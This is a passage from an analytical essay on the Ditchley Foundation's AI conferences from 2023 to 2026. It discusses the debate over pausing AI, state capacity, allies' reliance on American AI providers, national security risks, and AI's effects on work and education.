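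The appointments also have simpler explanations. In a speech transcribed in Chatham House's *Global AI Governance* in mid-2023, the minister Chloe Smith introduced Hogarth as an entrepreneur, investor and co-author of the annual State of AI Report. She praised a report by Tony Blair and William Hague but did not mention Ditchley, though one would not expect her to pay tribute to it at another institute's event. Clifford already chaired ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. Ditchley also chooses people whose careers are already advancing. Jung-Woo Ha, then head of Naver's AI laboratory, became the South Korean president's senior secretary for AI in 2025, and the two-day conference is very unlikely to have been the reason.

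No minister or participant appears to have said publicly that the February conference led to an appointment or a policy. People who later worked together may have first met there. Ditchley aims for this kind of effect, which is also the hardest to document.

More information is available about the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, which scientists from China and the West held at Ditchley Park that October. The organisations involved describe it slightly differently. FAR.AI, a safety research group, wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that it had organised and facilitated the event, with Ditchley and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI as partners. In *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation lists among its own achievements convening, with Berkeley, "a pre-discussion"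 for the Bletchley summit.

The scientists wanted governments to register powerful models, require independent audits and set red lines that would trigger an immediate shutdown, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Only one signatory, the mathematician Yang-Hui He, had attended the February conference.

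CHAI published the statement on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. At Bletchley, governments and companies agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models, according to the chair's statement in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). That resembles what the scientists had asked for, but by June the three laboratories had already promised Britain access to their models. The dialogue therefore can't have been the origin of the testing agreement, though it may have helped Chinese and Western researchers understand each other before the summit.

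### Arroyo's argument for boldness

A month after some guests at Ditchley had argued for a slowdown, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It said powerful systems should be developed only "once we are confident that their effects will be ..." and the risks manageable. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) objected that this demanded nearly perfect foresight. That seems too harsh, since medicines regulators ask for confidence without expecting perfect foresight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought a pause was not enough and wanted to "shut it all down".

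Arroyo took the opposite side in Foreign Policy magazine. The foundation posted an extract from *The least risky AI strategy is a bold one* (2024) on 4 September 2024, but the original may be some months older. Arroyo writes that driverless taxis in Phoenix and San Francisco are about to begin trials on freeways. Waymo started such trials in Phoenix in January 2024 and in San Francisco that August, so the article probably dates from between late 2023 and the summer of 2024.

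The argument in the extract runs as follows:

1. AI gives us plenty to worry about before machines turn against us, and people have always managed to create mayhem without it.
2. Most of the near- and mid-term risks depend on malicious human actions.
3. Seeing the risks this way helps us to appreciate the possibilities, because AI may soon create knowledge faster than at any time in history, with biotechnology among the first fields to benefit.
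4. Only the most privileged could find it attractive to stop at the present state of technology.
5. Boldness is therefore the least risky strategy.

For the second step, Arroyo quotes a 2021 Stanford study's warning that criminals, rogue states and extremists could use AI to manipulate people. The quotation comes from the study's discussion of disinformation, in a chapter that also covers dangers that don't involve malice, such as courts relying on biased statistics and medical systems that work badly for some patients. Even if malicious people were the main danger, that would not count against a pause, because a pause would also delay terrorists' access to better models. Arroyo would need to show that new models help defenders more than attackers, and he does not try to do so in the extract.

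The step is also hard to reconcile with Arroyo's own conference note. Participants feared that a model might fail to do what a well-meaning person intended, or that somebody might create an AGI by accident, and neither danger requires a criminal. Arroyo's qualification, "near- and mid-term", excludes these cases only if AGI is a long way off, and some of the guests thought it could be three years away or less. Arroyo was reporting their opinions without endorsing them, and may have found those guests unconvincing. But then the disagreement is about timing, and calling boldness the least risky course assumes that AGI is a long way off.

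The essay's strongest point is about privilege. A comfortable person in Oxfordshire loses little if medical research takes another decade, while someone with an incurable disease may lose everything. But this argument works better against Yudkowsky's shutdown than against the letter's proposed six-month pause, which covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Driverless taxis would have kept running, and biologists could have kept using existing models. Rapid AI development also carries risks for the less privileged. Arroyo predicted in his note that AI would take outsourced work from developing countries and might widen inequality, and a catastrophe would hit the poor at least as hard as the rich.

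Better arguments against a pause come from people who share the fear of losing control. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would make alignment research worse, because researchers need to test their ideas on the most capable models, and that it would push development towards countries with looser rules. Her argument is much weaker against what Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* calls a surgical pause, in which the leading laboratory waits until models are close to dangerous and then uses its lead over its rivals to work on safety. Researchers could then test their ideas on the relevant models, and one company could pause without a treaty. But it is hard to know when to stop, especially when models' abilities surprise their developers.

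The race with China remains the most common reason for thinking that a pause would fail. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Graylin calls the belief that China would carry on if America slowed down "complete BS". Both his claim and the usual claim that China would never slow down are overstated, since nobody has tested them.

The campaign for restraint has grown since Arroyo wrote. A statement of October 2025, quoted in the EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and strong public support. In 2026 the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes a pause, complained that AI's biggest supporters and critics now agreed that companies should stop developing more advanced AI until they understood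 where the technology was going. A pause that the leading companies favour raises Arroyo's question about privilege in a new form, because it could protect their lead. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, wanted people to take Anthropic's warning about AI seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

Arroyo's public position has also become more cautious, at least in what the foundation publishes. Ditchley developed the ten Dumfries House Principles with AI companies and others after a meeting called by King Charles, and launched them on 4 December 2026. The principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress, but also state that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". The Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that they require developers to address "potential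 existential risks" and require human control because the "stakes are ultimate". Arroyo may not have chosen every word of this joint text, but endorsed it as a framework to guide choices. The principles allow for a pause without calling for one, and they include no test for when prudence would require a company to stop.

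## What AI should do for the state, its security and its workers: the conferences of 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, eleven months after its conference on large models, Ditchley turned from whether to slow AI down to what democratic governments should do with it. The organisers wanted these states to compete better abroad and to develop more "inner resilience" at home. In a background brief, *UK AI Strategy* (2024), the think tank Demos and the AI governance research centre GovAI reviewed British policy so far and invited the guests to consider how well Britain was preparing to preserve democracy and what it could do better.

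### Three jobs for the state

The organisers divided the state's work into three roles and assigned a working group to each. As protector, the state guards its citizens against enemies abroad and criminals at home. The Ditchley Foundation included diplomacy and immigration in this role, because no state is content to stop threats only "at the goal line". The main question was how to use AI for security while "remaining truly democratic, free and good".

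The organisers worried about military AI because it produces fast, confident decisions that are sometimes wrong, and because it may find previously safe targets. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. A state that expects an enemy to find its hidden missiles has a reason to fire them early. At home, image recognition could help the police catch people who exploit children online, but the organisers saw little evidence that judges or the law could cope with rapid advances in such tools.

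The second job is to frame the economy, which here also covered research and public services. The organisers asked how AI could make social security and the running of the economy "more targeted, equitable and effective". Those aims can conflict. The Dutch tax authority, for example, targeted suspicious claims for childcare benefit with an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. The organisers also asked whether existing public services could continue with some gains in productivity or would need rebuilding.

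The question for the democratic state was how AI could make representation "better and more complete" and officials more accountable. The organisers worried about deepfakes and about power ending up with "an obscure few". They also asked what hope citizens affected by the technology have of keeping up with it if even diligent researchers can't.

A drawback of this division of labour was that the people discussing AI for the police met in a separate room from those discussing checks on the executive, and the two groups compared results only in the afternoon.

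### What state capacity means

The organisers acknowledged that nobody had settled what state capacity means for AI. They listed three approaches:

- An index combines many measures into a score. Their example was the Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights.
- A simpler measure is how much AI expertise a government has on its staff, for which they cited the first progress report of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce.
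- A broader assessment looks at which aspects of AI add to competent government and which detract from it. They took this from a Chatham House paper by Arthur Holland Michel.

They then divided the broader approach into two versions. The limited version covers what a country needs to invent and use AI, such as skills, laws and infrastructure. The fuller version also covers how AI and the effort to acquire it affect the workings of the state and the freedom of its citizens.

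Whether state capacity has risen can depend on the definition. If a police force buys facial recognition and trains its officers to use it well, capacity has risen under the limited definition, and probably on an index too. Under the fuller definition, the answer also depends on whether people can still join a protest without the police identifying them. The fuller definition suits a conference about democracy best, but it is very hard to quantify, which gives ministers a reason to count experts instead.

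According to the Ditchley Foundation, the conclusion was that AI can help to improve and manage democracy but will not "fix" it, because strengthening institutions and getting people to work together remain human responsibilities. Few people would dispute that, but it corrects the terms of reference, in which the organisers asked how AI could make democracy more representative, assuming that it could. A ministry can use a language model to summarise 50,000 consultation responses overnight, but the minister can ignore the summary as easily as the responses. "Manage" is an unfortunate verb, since "managed democracy" is a common name for Russia's system of elections without real competition.

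Participants also described a tension between the need to regulate AI and the "frontier mindset" that innovation requires, and said that companies and governments both wanted to help build the technology. They hoped to use AI to improve services such as healthcare, and expected lifelong learning to reduce its effect on jobs. The foundation's account of the outcome does not mention the question of how far to depend on the United States, which was the hardest choice in the terms of reference.

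### Reliance on American AI

Most Western-aligned countries already rely on the United States for nuclear deterrence, and the organisers expected them to become reliant on American companies for foundation models as well. They thought AI would take effect so quickly that countries would have to choose between relying heavily on one of the superpowers, which was the fastest route to the technology, and funding a bold programme to build their own. For American allies, the superpower would in practice be the United States, which objects to allies using both its AI and China's.

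The nuclear comparison understates the problem. A deterrent works without anyone firing it, but hospitals and tax offices would use AI all day and would notice within minutes if the supplier cut them off. American companies also compete with businesses in the countries that would depend on them, and the organisers feared that this reliance would deprive those businesses of data.

Building an alternative takes more than money. The Ditchley Foundation described four obstacles:

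- **Data:** Most of it is on American platforms. The organisers repeated a common saying that data belongs to the state in China, to companies in the United States and to citizens in Europe, which makes it harder for European companies to combine. They saw an opportunity in better-organised health records.
- **Computing power:** Countries that missed the first wave may struggle to get chips and cloud expertise even if they can pay.
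- **Talent:** The right people may be hard to find.
- **Capital:** Markets outside the United States struggle to provide enough money for companies to grow.

The European Union hoped to use its power as a regulator instead, but the organisers doubted that this would work for AI as it had for data protection. They also raised open models as a way to avoid depending on the American companies. A government that has downloaded such a model can keep running it whatever the developer does, so it need not fear a sudden cut-off. It still needs chips and someone to develop the next model. The best open models are now Chinese, and security officials may worry more about using those than about subscribing to American ones.

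The two options leave out the middle one in Hermann Hauser's three tests, which was to buy from several countries. Ditchley's later meetings moved towards it. Participants had already warned about over-reliance on foreign technology in 2023, as the Ditchley Foundation recorded, and they returned to the subject in February 2024 at a conference on jobs and schools. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *The impact of AI on work and education* (2024), the seven major technology companies were American, and Britain, "without a billion-dollar tech company", had to accept decisions made elsewhere. The figure must be a slip, since investors had valued the London payments company Revolut at $33 billion in 2021, though Britain did lack a trillion-dollar company. Others at the conference replied that consumers get most of the benefits of new technology anyway.

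By early 2025 the Ditchley Foundation was less sure of America as a supplier of AI. It asked whether the United States and its companies would "remain willing to share AI capabilities with allies", and what allies could contribute to earn a say in decisions. British and American officials and investors had proposed one idea at a Ditchley meeting in November 2024. This was TRAIN, a transatlantic network that would combine data sets with access to the chips used for AI. It would help with two of the four obstacles and give allies more AI, but little more independence if most of the chips were in America.

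In 2026 the organisers more or less abandoned the second half of the original choice. The Ditchley Foundation's *Digital sovereignty for middle powers in an age of AI and* (2026), which announced a March conference, called full national self-sufficiency "unrealistic" because frontier AI costs so much. It defined digital sovereignty as the ability to act independently, with confidence that services will stay available, sensitive data will stay private and AI systems will follow domestic law. A country can have this ability to varying degrees, so it has to decide which dependencies it can tolerate.

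Participants at the March meeting examined competing ideas of digital sovereignty and how to keep some freedom of action, according to *Digital sovereignty for middle powers II* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation's outline for a follow-up in June. The organisers wrote that most middle powers "cannot meaningfully disentangle" from American cloud and AI providers, despite worries about American law, corporate power and political volatility. For June, they planned to look for weak points throughout the technology, test hybrid arrangements with the big cloud companies and find sources of leverage. The Netherlands has some leverage through ASML, but few middle powers have anything comparable.

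Participants at a policy lab in April 2026 warned that states pursue different policies under the name of "sovereignty" and may misunderstand each other, according to the British International Studies Association's *AI Policy Lab Executive Summary* (2026). The summary also includes the advice that states should concentrate pragmatically on what they can do.

Ditchley took up the obstacles of talent and capital separately. On 14 April 2026 Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and AI investor, contributed to a discussion of AI's effects on economies and nation-states. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley Science and Technology Group Discussion, Spring 2026* (2026) describes it as partly a way to shape future work, including on scaling up British innovation, which became the subject of a September conference. The conference plan, the Ditchley Foundation's *Mobilise* (2026), says that Britain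 and Europe are good at starting technology companies but do not grow them to scale. The organisers thought others had already diagnosed this well, so they wanted to discuss why the remedies had failed and to find a plan that would not have to wait for Europe to unify its capital markets. Ditchley's guests had discussed much the same problem in 2020, which suggests the organisers were right that it did not need another diagnosis.

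### National security in February 2025

The 2024 elections were the Ditchley Foundation's starting point for its conference on AI and national security, held from 27 February to 1 March 2025. The organisers found that most attempts to disrupt the elections with AI-generated disinformation had not been decisive, although many commentators had expected disruption. Romania, where a court annulled the presidential vote, was a possible exception. One explanation was that people believe what suits their biases, so a crude cartoon can mislead them as well as a realistic video can. If so, more realistic fakes will not necessarily do more damage.

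Other dangers did seem to grow with the technology. An enemy might use AI to work out how a country's power, water and transport systems depend on each other, and understand them better than the country itself does. Defenders need the same knowledge, but a democracy can't watch its own people closely enough to gather all of it. Analysts have already shown what outsiders can do with commercial satellite images. They used daily pictures from the company Planet to train a system to recognise a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, traced the balloon back to its launch site, and then found others from the same place.

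The organisers also thought attackers might have a lasting advantage. A criminal can use an unreliable AI system early and put up with its mistakes, while a power company that does the same may damage its own network.

They asked whether AI needed a treaty like the one on nuclear weapons, with inspectors. Nuclear inspectors can look for reactors and enriched uranium. AI would be harder to inspect because private companies develop most of it, much of it has both civilian and military uses, and anybody can copy an open model. The largest training runs need enormous data centres, so a treaty might cover those, but inspectors would have a much harder time with a model already released.

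After the conference, the Ditchley Foundation reported that almost all participants thought AI would be transformative, and said it was developing faster than they had expected. Participants thought governments understood this intellectually but had not acted on it, and that the gap between what governments said about AI and what they did was growing. They singled out the threat from biological and chemical weapons.

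They proposed that leaders take part in realistic crisis exercises to experience the scale of the change. This makes sense if the problem is that ministers know about AI only from briefings. In an exercise, a minister may discover that nobody in the room knows who can order a company to switch off a model. But exercises cover only the crises that somebody has thought of, and they do more to improve the response to an attack than to prevent one. Preventing a biological attack also takes routine work, such as checking who orders synthetic DNA.

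Two weeks earlier, Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle announced the change in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* and said the institute's scientists were studying whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons. The renaming was mostly a statement, but the institute does test models, including on how well they can break into simulated company networks. The British government can therefore measure some of the dangers discussed at Ditchley, which few governments could do in 2023. These tests do not show whether hospitals and power companies could withstand such an attack.

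International rules have developed more slowly, and the gap that participants complained about is still wide in this area. UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and governments have long disagreed over whether any rules should be binding.

### Work and education

Ditchley discussed work and education together in February 2024 because the organisers expected each to change the other. In the terms of reference, also titled *The impact of AI on work and education* (2024), they reasoned that employers would want different things from schools and that people who had learned with AI would bring different habits to work. They had surveyed some of their university interns and found that many used AI every day, especially non-native English speakers at English-speaking universities. The sample was small and unusual, but it gives some support to their description of AI as "a great leveller".

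Participants came away with three priorities:

1. Gather evidence on how government, businesses, schools, universities and the armed forces are responding to AI.
2. Give businesses incentives to share data on what happens when they adopt it.
3. Raise public awareness of AI, including among children, whose social media feeds it already selects.

All three involve gathering and sharing information. That was a reasonable place to start, because nobody was systematically recording how jobs were changing. The second is the hardest, since a company that is replacing staff is unlikely to want to publicise it. For schools, participants suggested using public procurement to get data from suppliers of educational technology.

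Participants heard that some employers were considering dramatic cuts in graduate recruitment. The Ditchley Foundation warned that this could save money now but leave a shortage of skilled people later. Each company can hope to hire experienced staff trained by its rivals, but not if they all stop training. Participants asked whether companies should get the same tax relief for investing in people as in equipment, and whether a tax on data could help to pay for lifelong learning. They also discussed a universal basic income and the state as employer of last resort, but none of these ideas became a priority.

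Participants were more optimistic than gloomy, but disagreed about how quickly change would come. Electricity took 30 to 40 years to spread fully, but anyone with a browser can use a language model straight away. Some firmly believed that people would always want human teachers and carers, but the summary says such assumptions might erode "even, in fact, by next week".

Participants were also uneasy about AI managers, which could supervise any number of workers but would be hard to hold to account. They recalled the British Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of branch managers on the evidence of faulty accounting software. They saw another warning in former mining towns, where many people never moved into new industries and unemployment lasted for generations. The 33 named participants included four people from the Department for Education and staff from HP, Meta and Google DeepMind,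 but again nobody from a trade union.

Participants thought AI could improve all pupils' school results and still widen the gap between the best and worst, particularly if private schools bought better systems. They were interested in giving each pupil a personal AI tutor and as long as necessary to master the same material, whereas pupils now usually get the same time and learn different amounts. They added that school also serves to teach children to live with people unlike themselves. They thought universities could not assume that a degree would remain the main signal of ability.

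The conference planned for February 2026 followed the first of the 2024 priorities. The Ditchley Foundation's *AI and work* (2026) sets out a plan to study security, defence, science and technology, where AI was already changing the work, and to draw lessons for the rest of the economy. The organisers wanted to find "no regret actions", steps worth taking however fast AI develops, and to discuss how people and machines can work in teams as AI moves from assisting with tasks to carrying them out on its own. However, scientists and intelligence analysts are an odd sample, because they are highly trained and their employers have strong reasons to keep a person responsible for the result. The lessons may not protect workers in a call centre, where the employer has fewer such reasons.

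Ditchley held a separate summit on higher education from 4 to 6 November 2026 with the Lumina Foundation, an American funder of education after high school and one of Ditchley's donors. The outline, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley-Lumina Summit* (2026), predicted that AI would "mechanise everything it is capable of touching". It argued that the benefits would depend on colleges and universities developing the human abilities that people need alongside very capable machines, and it proposed a discussion of how these institutions should adapt. This premise suits Lumina's interests as a funder of higher education. Participants in 2024 had been more open to the possibility that people would learn those abilities elsewhere, and had expected other routes and credentials to compete with the degree.
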